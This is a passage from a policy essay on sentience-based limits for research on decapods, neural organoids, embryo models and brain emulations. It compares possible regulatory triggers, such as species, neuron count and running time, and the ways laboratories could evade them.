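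Decapods are still outside the 1986 Act, although the Home Secretary can add invertebrates by order. *Decapods*, a Home Office call for evidence, acknowledged that little was known about their use in science. In May 2025 the minister Jarvis said that the department did not need advice from its animal research committee at that stage (Jarvis, 2025, *Shellfish*). By March 2026 it had changed course. Reynolds told the committee that the Home Office would seek its advice, but would start with voluntary reporting and welfare standards led by industry (Reynolds, 2026, *Regulation of decapods*). Another minister described bringing decapods under the Act as only a potential future step (Jones, 2026, *Animal Experiments*). An open letter from 126 academics and professionals, published on 26 November, confirms that the Act still excludes them (Veit, 2026, *Breaking News*).

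A British laboratory may therefore need a licence to experiment on a nautilus, which met one criterion in Birch's review, but not to do the same experiment on a crab, which met five. The Home Office has practical reasons for delay, since inspectors need expertise and laboratories need time to prepare. But these reasons concern administering the licensing system, and the government has already accepted that decapods are sentient. The letter's signatories also point out that no standing process determines when new evidence about other animals, such as insects, should prompt a review.

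### What the simple marks cost

Animal research law shows that legislators can base a limit on concern about suffering and have staff apply it with a calendar or a species list. Scientists and legislators argue about sentience when they set the limit, and a laboratory cannot reopen the argument by claiming that its own fish feel nothing. However, any mistake in the limit affects every animal it covers or leaves out until somebody with the authority to correct it does so. UK ministers can change these limits more easily than the fourteen-day rule, but the case of decapods shows that they can still be slow to act.

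A limit can also change how people describe the animals outside it. The study of inflamed zebrafish states that larvae under 120 hours old "are not considered animals", and the colorectal cancer study says that EU law treats the earliest stages as equivalent to cells in a dish. The directive merely excludes these larvae from its scope until they can feed. Researchers who take this exclusion as a scientific finding about the larvae have little reason to ask whether a four-day-old fish can feel pain, or to give it an anaesthetic in case it can.

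## Sentience limits proposed for neural organoids and embryo models

A legislature can list zebrafish by species, and a technician can see when one starts to feed. Neural organoids and embryo models have no such markers. Neural organoids are brain-like tissues grown from stem cells. Embryo models imitate an early embryo but are also grown from stem cells, not a fertilised egg. Scientists, philosophers and official bodies have been trying to decide how far researchers may develop both, and several of the proposals depend on when sentience begins.

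### What could trigger a gate for an organoid

A human neural organoid is typically the size of a lentil and contains several million cells, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' May 2026 report *Neural organoids*. It has no blood vessels, so the cells in the middle die once it grows beyond a few millimetres across. Most organoids resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, and scientists broadly agree that no current organoid can feel anything.

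Researchers are trying to overcome these limitations. They have joined four organoids into a model of the pathway that carries pain and touch signals to the brain. They have also transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, where the tissue connected with the rats' brains and could influence their behaviour.

Most of the criteria that Birch and colleagues used to assess sentience in crabs and octopuses are of little help with neural organoids, because they concern behaviour, such as guarding a wound or giving up a reward. An organoid in a dish can do neither, so the remaining evidence is its anatomy and electrical activity.

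In 2018 Andrea Lavazza, a philosopher, and Marcello Massimini, a neuroscientist who had helped to develop the perturbational complexity index, suggested adapting that index to organoids. The limit would apply when an organoid's response to stimulation was as complex as a conscious brain's. But organoids can't report whether they were conscious, so researchers could not check whether a cut-off was correct. Simpler signs of activity are even less informative. One team recorded oscillations in cortical organoids, but the working brains of species from flies to humans produce them.

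The bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed regulating an organoid according to the gestational age of the fetal brain it matches. A regulator would then need to know when a fetus can first feel, which is disputed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2024 report *Human stem cell-based embryo models* gives the usual estimate for pain as 24 to 28 weeks, though some researchers now think it is possible at 12 weeks. It also cites Anna Ciaunica and colleagues, who see possible signs of awareness in fetal movements at 12 to 14 weeks.

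An organoid may not match any single gestational age. Researchers have kept some alive for five years, but these do not resemble a five-year-old's brain. A model of the cortex alone might have cells as mature as those of a late fetus but no brainstem.

Birch and Heather Browning suggested in 2021 that animal research law should cover organoids. They argued that proportionate protection should not wait for proof of sentience. Their proposal would use existing inspectors and licences. But the UK's 1986 Act protects only non-human animals, identified by species and stage of development. Parliament would need a new test for organoids, unless it required a licence for every one of them, including pieces of cortical tissue that nobody suspects are sentient.

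Birch offered a more specific trigger in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). An organoid would deserve precautions if it had, or was connected to, a working brainstem that regulated arousal and produced cycles of sleep and waking. Laboratories could check for this much more easily than for pain. But the trigger favours brainstem theories of consciousness like Merker's. Anyone who thinks feedback within the cortex is enough for consciousness would say the trigger leaves out the organoids most likely to be conscious.

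### A definition still to be written

Official bodies have mostly decided to wait before setting sentience limits for organoids. In 2021 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine considered it extremely unlikely that organoids would have awareness or feel pain in the foreseeable future, and advised revisiting the question as organoids became more complex. In its guidelines of the same year, the ISSCR likewise found no evidence of consciousness or pain perception in organoids, but asked researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids mature or as laboratories join several together. ISSCR (2025) revised only the section on embryo models, so this advice still stands.

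China has gone slightly further. Its ethics guidelines of April 2025 call for several methods of monitoring organoids for signs of emerging consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity checked against other biological markers. According to an English commentary, however, the guidelines contain no quantitative thresholds, so they don't specify a reading at which a laboratory must stop.

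The UK's Nuffield Council on Bioethics said in a March 2024 briefing, *Neural Organoids in Research*, that it was an open question which anatomical or functional "hallmarks" might show that an organoid was conscious. The Council then set up an expert working group, which found in May 2026 that there was still no widespread agreement. For its own purposes, the group defined sentience as the capacity to experience feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. It judged new legislation premature and asked regulators, funders, tissue banks and scientists to write guidance together, including a shared definition of sentience in organoids and a list of features that may indicate it.

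Finding one of these features would not stop a project. It would prompt a closer ethical review, so this would be a gate that researchers could pass with permission. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggested some features to start from:

- biological complexity comparable to that of humans or protected animals
- a connection to a living body or a computer that lets the tissue interact with its surroundings
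- transplantation into an animal at an embryonic or other sensitive stage
- an experimental aim such as reproducing responses to pain or enhancing cognition

Judging complexity takes expertise and some view of which kinds of complexity matter. The other criteria concern what the researchers intend to do, so a reviewer could check them largely by reading the research plan. They are therefore the easiest part of the proposal to administer, although nobody knows how closely they track feeling.

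Even a good list would not help with projects that no reviewer hears about. UK institutions do not consistently record their work on organoids, and the Council recommended that they start doing so. Some work may never pass through an institution's ethics committee. A Swiss company rents out remote access to living neural cultures for about $1,000 a month and does not require customers to say how they use them.

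BNA (2026), the newsletter of the British Neuroscience Association, reports that participants at a meeting agreed to set up an alliance to write the guidance. The Nuffield Council announced the alliance on 29 October 2026 in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*. The alliance's members include the Human Tissue Authority and the Home Office unit that regulates animal experiments. Its likely tasks include developing "a shared understanding of what is meant by sentience" in organoids.

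The definition was still unwritten when the alliance formed, eight years after Lavazza and Massimini's proposal. Writing it may be easier than choosing the features, since the working group's version is close to the one that scientists already use for animals. To choose the features, the members will have to decide between theories of consciousness or find a list that supporters of different theories can all accept.

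### Why a day count fails for embryo models

An embryo model's age can be counted from the day its stem cells are put together, but that age is a poor guide to its stage of development. In one kind of device, stem cells can form structures resembling the early primitive streak within 48 hours, while an embryo takes about fourteen days to form the streak. A fourteen-day legal limit would allow that model to develop for twelve days after reaching the stage the limit was meant to prevent.

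Parliament dealt with cloned embryos by changing the definition of day one in the 14-day limit. That would not work for embryo models, because they have no standard pace of development. A limit based on the primitive streak would also miss some models, since a model may develop past that stage without forming a streak.

Embryo models differ greatly from one another. A blastoid imitates the whole embryo at about the end of its first week. A gastruloid imitates some features of an embryo between 14 and 21 days old but lacks many of its parts. A limit that suits a nearly complete model could stop harmless work on a model with only a few tissues.

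### Treating a model as an embryo

Australia applies its existing embryo law to embryo models. Regulators treat a model as an embryo if it could reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears, even if it never forms one. Such a model needs a licence and falls under the fourteen-day rule. The licensing committee's guidance includes the examples of a blastoid from 2022 that counted as an embryo and a gastruloid from 2023 that did not, because it did not have all the parts of a normally developing embryo.

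This interpretation gives laboratories a legal answer, but it may have severely hindered research. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote that the interpretation had "effectively halted" research on embryo models in Australia. The briefing may overstate the damage, because the Council was arguing against the same approach in the UK and had described the effect only as restrictive in its 2024 report. The Australian approach is broader than preventing suffering requires, since it restricts models at a stage when an embryo has no nervous system.

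Other bodies have proposed a longer limit of 28 days. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended it both for embryos and for models that might one day be able to develop into a human being. An ethics group of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) chose it for models that pass a test of equivalence to embryos, but would judge a model's stage by its form rather than the time elapsed. This avoids the problem of models developing at an uneven pace, although someone has to examine each model to decide its stage.

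Equivalence is also hard to test, because the most direct way to find out whether a human model could develop into a baby would be to put it in a womb, which almost everyone wants to forbid. The ESHRE group would instead look for live births from similar models in several other mammals. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics objects that human models would not necessarily lag behind animal ones, so this evidence could come too late.

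### The UK code and the Nuffield threshold

The HFEA says its licensing powers do not cover embryo models. In 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a research centre, and the Progress Educational Trust (PET) published a voluntary code to fill the gap. It proposes a register of research and a committee that would limit each project to "the minimum time needed to achieve the scientific objective proposed". Funders and institutions would have to enforce the code, for example by making grants conditional on compliance.

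The code sets no fixed upper limit, on the grounds that too little was known about the models and that a voluntary code lacked the authority to set one. It also treats a limit as unnecessary for now, because it puts the start of pain perception at around 28 weeks. But the code ties the time allowed to the scientific objective, so a more ambitious objective brings a longer limit. Under its wording, a team that wanted to study a later stage of the nervous system would need more time.

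The Nuffield Council supported the code but wanted the committee to have an upper threshold as well. It chose Carnegie stage 23, the last stage before an embryo becomes a fetus. The Carnegie system classifies embryos by their physical features, so it does not require counting days from a starting point. An embryo normally reaches stage 23 at 56 to 60 days, and the Council chose this stage to leave a safety margin before the earliest estimates of when pain or awareness begins.

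Under this proposal, no model should develop features consistent with stage 23 or beyond if:

- it has the potential to develop a capacity for pain or awareness
- the research is exploring whether models could be used for reproduction
- researchers have genetically altered it so that it cannot develop those capacities, and continuing would reduce public confidence in research

The last condition resembles Warnock's objection to keeping an embryo alive under anaesthetic. A laboratory could in principle disable a model's ability to feel pain and then grow it into something much like a fetus. The Council expected the public to object even if the model felt nothing, and it set this condition to protect confidence in science rather than the model's welfare.

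The Council restricted the threshold to these cases so that it would not stop harmless work on partial models. But this restriction requires much of the judgement that a physical stage was supposed to avoid, because the committee must decide whether a particular model could ever develop the capacity for pain before applying the threshold on those grounds. The Council also acknowledges that laboratories might cross the line by accident, if features of stage 23 develop unnoticed and are discovered only after the experiment has ended. For these reasons, it wanted the committee to apply the threshold with discretion, and Parliament to leave it out of the law for now.

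PET did not take up the proposal immediately. Its *Governance and law reform proposals for stem-cell-based embryo models* said that the Council's longer-term recommendations deserved careful consideration, but that setting up the code's own structures came first.

### The ISSCR's change of approach

From 2021 the ISSCR divided embryo models into two classes. "Integrated" models contained both embryonic tissue and supporting tissue, such as the kind that forms the placenta. They seemed more likely to develop as an embryo does, so only they needed specialised review. But some models in the other class also developed complex features, and PET's *Complexity without ethics* recounts that the UK code's drafters called the distinction unhelpful.

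In 2025 the ISSCR abandoned its four-year-old distinction between more and less worrying embryo models. It now says every three-dimensional embryo model should have a clear scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. A project's endpoint is easy to check once it has been agreed, but the guidelines do not set the same endpoint for every project.

According to PET's *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*, the update also bans growing a human embryo model to viability in an artificial system, which is known as ectogenesis. The guidelines already prohibited transferring a model to the uterus of a person or an animal, and the new wording specifies a living host.

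Researchers kept looking for a more general limit. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026) proposes two levels of oversight based on a single fixed limit, partly to prevent restrictions that could hold the field back for decades. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces an ethical framework by the developmental biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues. As its title suggests, researchers were still discussing in September 2026 which features should matter.

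Moris also co-wrote a guide to "embedded ethics", which the German science news service idw describes as continuous ethical reflection while researchers design and carry out experiments. This could improve decisions inside a laboratory, but it does not set an agreed point at which outsiders can expect the work to stop.

### Agreement on acts and disagreement about feeling

The UK code, the Nuffield Council's 2024 proposals and the ISSCR's 2025 guidelines forbid the same acts but limit development in different ways.

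| | Transfer to a uterus | Growth to viability outside the body | Limit on other development |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code | Forbidden | Forbidden | The minimum time each experiment needs |
| Nuffield Council | Forbidden, and should be illegal | Forbidden | Carnegie stage 23, for some models |
| ISSCR | Forbidden | Forbidden | An endpoint defined for each project |

The bans on acts are bright lines, or close to it, because nobody needs a theory of consciousness to establish whether a scientist put an embryo model into a uterus. As with the fourteen-day limit, people can also support the ban on transfer for different reasons, such as fear for the woman's safety or a belief that the model has the moral status of an embryo.

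BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026) argues that if models copy embryos in the ways that matter morally, they should have the same moral status as embryos. It accepts that different regulations might still be justified.

The bans were also easier to agree on because they barely restricted researchers' work, as was true of the fourteen-day limit in 1990. The Nuffield Council found no evidence of anyone trying to use embryo models for reproduction, and the ISSCR had already said that transfer lacked a compelling scientific rationale. Agreement may be harder to maintain if late-stage models ever become a promising source of tissue for patients.

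Everyone the Nuffield Council consulted also agreed that creating a model that could feel pain was undesirable. However, a ban on such models would be a standard, and it would be hard to apply because estimates of when pain begins differ by months. Participants in a UK public dialogue named several other warning signs, including an established nervous system, a brain and a resemblance to a fetus. In an embryo, the nervous system begins to form weeks before anyone thinks pain is possible, so a limit based on the nervous system would stop much more research than one based on pain.

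The acts that are easiest to forbid are not the ones most likely to cause suffering. A laboratory could grow an embryo model with a working nervous system in a dish without breaking the bans on growing one to viability or transferring one to a uterus, even if the model could feel pain.

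## Possible gates for brain emulation, tested for clarity and for fit

No regulator, funder or scientific society appears to have adopted a research gate for brain emulation or published a draft of one. The *Ethics Framework* from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes whole-brain emulation, lists moral status and safety review among its themes but doesn't specify when a project should stop. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the San Francisco company is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is, which would measure the emulation's quality but not its welfare. Anyone who wants a gate will therefore have to design one, starting with a trigger that suits the models researchers can build.

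### What researchers can run today

The fruit fly has the largest brain for which anyone has made a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons. In September 2026 an international team published one for a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map, which anyone can download, contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

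Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons, but not how strong or fast those connections are, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. To simulate a brain from a connectome, modellers have to guess these values or fit them to data. In a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron has the same settings, and a single number, found by trial and error, converts the count of connections into their strength. The model is crude, but stimulating the right sensory neurons in it produces activity typical of feeding or grooming.

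In March 2026 Eon Systems used that model, which has about 140,000 neurons, to drive a simulated fly body. The virtual fly follows a taste to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. It has almost no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger, and what its simulated eyes detect barely affects its behaviour. In a living fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon Systems uses only a few of them, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects controllers they had already trained to walk like a fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, concedes in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

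Work on mice is at a much earlier stage. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. That is roughly 0.2% of the volume of the brain, which has about 70 million neurons in total. Current projects aim for 2–3%. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Checking the results by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has since cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. The largest such map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 cells, of which researchers have fully checked 104.

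Simulations with far more neurons than a mouse has already exist, but they don't copy any particular brain. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran one with 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has. Its connections were random, and the computer regenerated them whenever it needed them because it could not store them all. Spaun, a model from the University of Waterloo, can perform simple mental tasks with 2.5 million neurons, but its designers worked out the wiring themselves.

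### Treating the copy like the animal

The best-known proposal for handling emulated animals is Sandberg's principle of analogy, under which researchers treat an emulation as if it had the mental properties of the animal it copies. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, explains that in practice, an experiment too painful to do on a living animal may also be too painful to do on its emulation. The principle is a policy for researchers who cannot find out whether emulations feel anything, and it doesn't assume that they do.

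*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* gives the principle some moral support by arguing that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if there is some relevant difference between them. Someone who wants to treat an emulated mouse worse than a living one therefore has to say which difference justifies it. A biological naturalist can answer that only living things are conscious. The argument doesn't refute that answer, but it rules out treating the emulation worse merely because it is new or convenient to use.

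Sandberg was proposing an ethics for virtual laboratory animals, but his principle can also serve as a gate. A regulator would identify the animal that supplied the brain, look it up in existing law, and require the same permission for the emulation. If the UK extended its animal research law in this way, an emulated mouse or octopus would need a licence, but an emulated fly would not. The animal's age would also matter. An emulation of a zebrafish larva would need a licence if the larva was scanned on its sixth day, but not if it was scanned on its fourth.

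An outsider could check all this from the scan records, without examining the model or holding any view about what it feels. They could also do so before anyone runs the emulation, which matters because an emulation that can suffer could start suffering as soon as it runs.

The gate would have the faults of animal law as well as its clarity. Emulated crabs would be as unprotected in British laboratories as living ones are. A licence also permits a good deal of pain if the research seems valuable enough. But a licence could set stricter conditions for an emulation than for a living mouse, because a laboratory might be able to switch off the circuits for pain whenever the experiment didn't need them, without the side effects of an anaesthetic.

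Human emulations would need different treatment, because animal research law does not cover people. The nearest equivalent is the law on research with human subjects, which generally requires their consent. The person whose brain was scanned could consent beforehand, but the emulation could not consent until it was running.

### Brains that fit no species label

The principle works best for a complete, accurate copy of one animal, and most early projects will not produce that.

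The mapped cubic millimetre of visual cortex came from a mouse. If a model of any mouse tissue counts as a mouse, a student simulating a few hundred neurons needs a licence. If only whole brains count, a laboratory can escape the definition by leaving out enough neurons. A legislature could list combinations of parts, such as any model that joins a mouse's brainstem to its cortex. A technician could use the map to check whether a model contains those parts, but the legislature would have to decide which parts matter for feeling, and the species label was supposed to avoid that dispute.

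Researchers can also alter an emulated brain by adding parts, deleting them or combining brains from different animals. Biologists have already done something similar with living tissue. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) describes mice that Kaganovsky and colleagues modified so that much of the cortex and hippocampus would not develop, leaving space that they filled with human neural organoids. Neither "mouse" nor "human" describes the resulting brain well. A regulator could apply to such mixtures the strictest rule that covers any of the contributing species. This approach is simple and cautious, but a mouse emulation with a few dozen human neurons would then fall under the rules for human emulations.

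Deleting brain circuits poses a bigger problem for a gate based only on species. Experimenting on an emulated mouse without pain circuits is kinder than experimenting on one with them, so a welfare policy should encourage laboratories to use the former. A species gate treats both mice the same, so it gives laboratories no reason to remove the circuits.

An emulation with the right wiring but badly wrong connection strengths may produce only noise, and assuming that it has the mind of a healthy mouse seems far too generous. But a regulator could exempt failed emulations only by testing for failure, and a laboratory that wanted the exemption could easily make its model look broken. A faulty model might also be in distress while failing every test of normal behaviour. It would be safer to apply the gate based on what the laboratory set out to copy, even if the copy fails. The gate would then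 stop many inert models, which would hold back research.

A network like Izhikevich's has no original, so the principle of analogy doesn't apply to it. This leaves a loophole for a laboratory that describes its model as "inspired by" the mouse and not copied from one. The source of the wiring data would usually show whether the model was copied, since nobody can guess the connections of 70 million neurons.

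### Five triggers and four questions

The table compares species with four other triggers a regulator could use. The entries are judgements, because no regulator has tried any of these triggers on emulations.

| Trigger | Can an outsider check it from records? | Does it rise with the risk of suffering? | Can a laboratory evade it? | Will the public understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | Yes, once the rule defines what to count | Loosely | Easily, by splitting or simplifying the model | Yes, though not why the limit is that number |
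| Species copied | Yes, from the records of the scan | Fairly well for whole brains, badly for parts and mixtures | Sometimes, by leaving parts out | Yes |
| Simulated running time | Yes, if the laboratory keeps every log | Only with the amount of suffering, not with whether there is any | Easily, by copying or restarting | It sounds familiar but misleads |
| Connection to a body or senses | Mostly, from the software | Weakly | Yes, by playing in recorded signals | Yes |
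| Match to recorded behaviour | Only by repeating the tests | Weakly | Yes, by not testing | Yes, though videos can mislead |

### Why fourteen days would not transfer

A limit on running time, the obvious rule to borrow from embryo research, is the worst of the five gates as a guide to when feeling begins. An embryo has no nervous system in its first fourteen days, but an emulation of an adult mouse has a complete one from the start. If the emulation can suffer on day fourteen, it can also suffer in the first second.

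A time limit could still restrict how much an emulation suffers, as a radiation limit restricts a worker's total dose. But the rule would have to specify whether it counted days on the laboratory's clock or days of simulated time, which are the same only at normal speed. At 1,000 times normal speed, an emulation gets through fourteen simulated days in about 20 minutes, while at a thousandth of normal speed it needs 14,000 days.

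| Speed of the emulation | Time needed for 14 simulated days | Simulated time in 14 days on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times normal | About 20 minutes | About 38 years |
| Normal | 14 days | 14 days |
| One-thousandth of normal | About 38 years | About 20 minutes |

The slow case is plausible, since some large simulations of the 2010s ran at least a thousand times slower than a real brain. A limit on clock time would let the fast emulation live through 38 years, so a limit on simulated time is clearly better. Even then, a fast emulation could use up its whole allowance in minutes, so any review would have to happen before the run.

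A laboratory could also get around a limit on simulated time by copying an emulation. Suppose it makes 1,000 copies of an emulated mouse and stops each after 13 days. No copy has exceeded a fourteen-day limit, but together they have run for 13,000 days, which is more than 35 years of experience if each copy's experience counts separately. The regulator could apply the fourteen-day limit to all the copies combined, which would give each of the 1,000 about 20 minutes.

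A pooled limit requires someone to track the total running time, which is difficult because emulations can be restarted. A laboratory can save an emulation in its initial state, run it for 13 days, delete the result and load the saved version again. The UK's fourteen-day rule can safely exclude time in storage because thawing a frozen embryo uses it up, but anyone with the file can load a saved emulation any number of times. A pooled limit would therefore have to cover every run anyone makes from the same scan.

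Part of this problem might disappear for human emulations. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports a talk in which Sandberg asked whether human emulations have "time-rate rights", meaning a right to live in real time so that they can deal properly with people outside the computer. If the law granted such a right, a simulated day would last as long as an ordinary one. The law would still have to deal with copying and instant erasure, which Gizmodo also lists as worries.

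### What a neuron limit would reward

A neuron limit has more to recommend it. A mouse has 70 million neurons, about 420 times as many as the male fly's 166,700, so a limit of one million would allow emulating a whole fly but not a whole mouse.

A limit on neuron count fits some projects poorly. It would forbid a simulation of ten cubic millimetres of mouse visual cortex, which would contain about 1.2 million neurons at the density of the piece already mapped. That simulation would have no brainstem and no sense except, at most, sight. The limit would allow a simulation of a larval zebrafish's brain, with around 100,000 neurons, although UK law protects the living fish once it can feed itself. Izhikevich's network had 100 billion neurons but resembled no animal. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild model had only 21 neurons in each region, but it was more like a whole animal than a large sheet of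 cortex is, because it joined many brain regions into one network.

Sandberg once wondered whether he was killing something when he switched off his computer and deleted a neural network. Live Science recounts that he decided the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria under his shoes, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. This kind of complexity depends on what the parts do and how they connect, so a neuron count measures only a little of it.

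Even a limit on neuron count can be ambiguous. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gave the size of Eon's model as over 125,000 neurons, while Eon Systems gives about 140,000. Both figures may be right if they include different cells, but whether the project was legal under a limit of 130,000 would depend on which one was used.

A more serious weakness is that a laboratory can split a brain between programs. Suppose the limit is one million neurons and a laboratory wants to run a model with 1.6 million:

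1. It puts 800,000 neurons into each of two programs, so that each is under the limit.
2. Each program works out which of its neurons fire during the next millisecond of simulated time.
3. The programs send each other a list of those neurons, and both move on to the following millisecond.

Every neuron receives the same signals at the same simulated moment as it would in a single program, so the same neurons fire. If computational functionalism is right and the undivided brain would feel pain, the divided one presumably would too.

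Engineers would split a large emulation across processors even if they weren't trying to evade a rule. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse-sized model needs one to two terabytes of memory. The largest processor they mention has 288 gigabytes, so the model would need at least four. A rule that counted neurons per program or per machine would therefore miss almost every emulation big enough to matter.

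The natural fix is to count together all the neurons whose signals can reach one another. However, this would include the neurons of separate emulated flies that can see one another in a virtual arena. At 166,700 neurons each, six flies would total 1,000,200, so the sixth would break the limit. If the regulator exempts signals that pass through a simulated body, a laboratory can label the link between two halves of a mouse brain as "sight". An expert could quickly detect this by looking at how much information crosses the link and where it goes, but enforcing the rule would then require the expert judgment that a countable limit was supposed to avoid.

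A laboratory could also reduce the count by simplifying its model. If each unit stands for the average activity of 100 neurons, a whole mouse brain needs only 700,000 units. Such a model may well be too crude to feel anything, but a neuron limit would allow it without anyone checking whether it can.

### Bodies and behaviour as warning signs

An emulation with a body is easier to feel sorry for than a list of firing neurons, and there are scientific reasons to think bodies matter. Pain usually starts with damage to the body. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how that system interacts with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that control of behaviour is centralised. If control is not centralised, a brain without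 a body lacks much of what makes an animal behave as it does.

People can feel pain in an amputated limb, and they can be frightened in dreams while their muscles are paralysed. An emulated mouse without a body might likewise be in pain but unable to move away or show it. A gate that closed only when a laboratory attached a body would not protect that mouse.

This gate would also be easy to avoid. Eon Systems simulates taste by activating the neurons that respond to sugar or to something bitter. A laboratory could play the same signals into those neurons from a file, with no virtual body or world. The regulator could extend the gate to any stimulation of sensory neurons, but researchers stimulate a model to find out whether it works, so the broader gate would stop nearly every useful experiment.

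Behaviour seems to offer firmer evidence because researchers can score it. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* states that the fly model Eon built on had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. A regulator might decide that any emulation scoring above some figure is too much like the animal to run without permission.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have shown how badly a gate based on behavior could go wrong. They connected a simulation of a roundworm's nervous system, which has 302 neurons, to a virtual fly body. They then used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards success, to train a separate network to translate the worm's output into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network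 connected in this way to the body Eon used might produce a walking fly.

Much of an emulated animal's skill in moving comes from its body model. The Carboncopies Foundation explains that Eon's body model has its own stabilisers and preset gait, which can turn a noisy, badly timed signal into a step. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests replacing the animal's wiring with random wiring to see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the behaviour is no evidence that the model has reproduced the brain. A gate based on behaviour would need this check every time. Otherwise, it would block research on a worm's nervous system in a fly's body but allow research on a complete mouse brain with no body.

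One advantage of using behaviour as a trigger is that laboratories want to publish good matches, so a team would find it hard to tell a journal that its emulation behaves just like a mouse while telling a regulator that it does not. But a team can score the match only after running the emulation, perhaps many times, and a team that expects a high score can delay testing.

Comparing the emulation's neural activity with the animal's would be harder to fake. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has simultaneously and individually recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and 1% of a mouse's. They add that the field has no standard tests of how good an emulation is.

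### Where a gate could still be enforced

Any of these gates would probably come too late for flies. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) describes how hobbyists built hundreds of demonstrations with simulated flies within weeks of the male fly connectome's release, including one that puts a fly on the user's desktop and another that connects one to *Super Mario 64*. Most of these demonstrations have little to do with a fly's mind. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most do not form a full loop from sensation to movement. In the best-known one, a fly plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, but its developer said that he had trained it on a single track and that it makes little use of what the fly sees.

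Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Webb thinks they are unlikely to be sentient but still feels uneasy, mainly because people treat something copied from a living animal with so little respect. He asks what will happen when the copy comes from a cat or a human baby, though he doesn't want the experiments to stop.

If new evidence persuaded a government that emulated flies could suffer, the government would have to find everyone with a copy of the model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, so people can run these models without a laboratory, and nobody inspects their logs. Limits on running time, connections to a body and the number of linked neurons all restrict what people do with the model after they download it.

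A gate based on species can close earlier, when somebody scans the brain or releases the map. Twenty electron microscopes running for five years are hard to hide, and whoever funds them could attach conditions. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, which suggests that a funder could reach most of those able to build a mouse connectome. These are strong practical reasons to prefer species to the other four triggers, even though it is hard to apply to parts and mixtures.

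Restricting access to connectomes would hinder research, because open data has helped the field greatly. Eon's fly depended on a connectome, a brain model and a body that other scientists had made public. If a funder allowed only licensed laboratories to have a whole mouse connectome, many neuroscientists with no interest in emulation would lose a map they could use to study disease. But the funder would have to decide before releasing the map, because it could not recall copies afterwards.

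## What happened when embryo research reached day fourteen

In 1990, Parliament forbade laboratories to keep human embryos for more than fourteen days. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, laboratories could then keep one alive for only five or six days. By 2003 the record was nine days, and in 2016 two teams came close enough to the limit that they had to stop. A funder that restricted access to a whole mouse connectome today would likewise be acting years before anyone could make one.

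### The experiments of 2016

The teams, at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York, both published their results in May 2016. The embryos attached to the dish without any womb tissue and continued to develop, so the researchers could watch a stage that normally happens out of sight, after implantation. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* that one of the discoveries, a tissue associated with the yolk sac, could not have been predicted from mice.

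The philosopher Françoise Baylis writes that the embryos lived for 12 to 13 days, though some other accounts say 14. The Cambridge team gave UK law as its reason for stopping. The United States has no such law, and the Rockefeller team cited the ISSCR's guidelines instead.

### What a record of obedience is worth

The 14-day rule did not bar any project before 2016, according to Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body*. Supporters often mention how long the rule has lasted, and Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, calls it remarkable for having stood the test of time for well over three decades. But for most of that period researchers were not able to break the rule, so they would have complied with it even if they had never heard of it.

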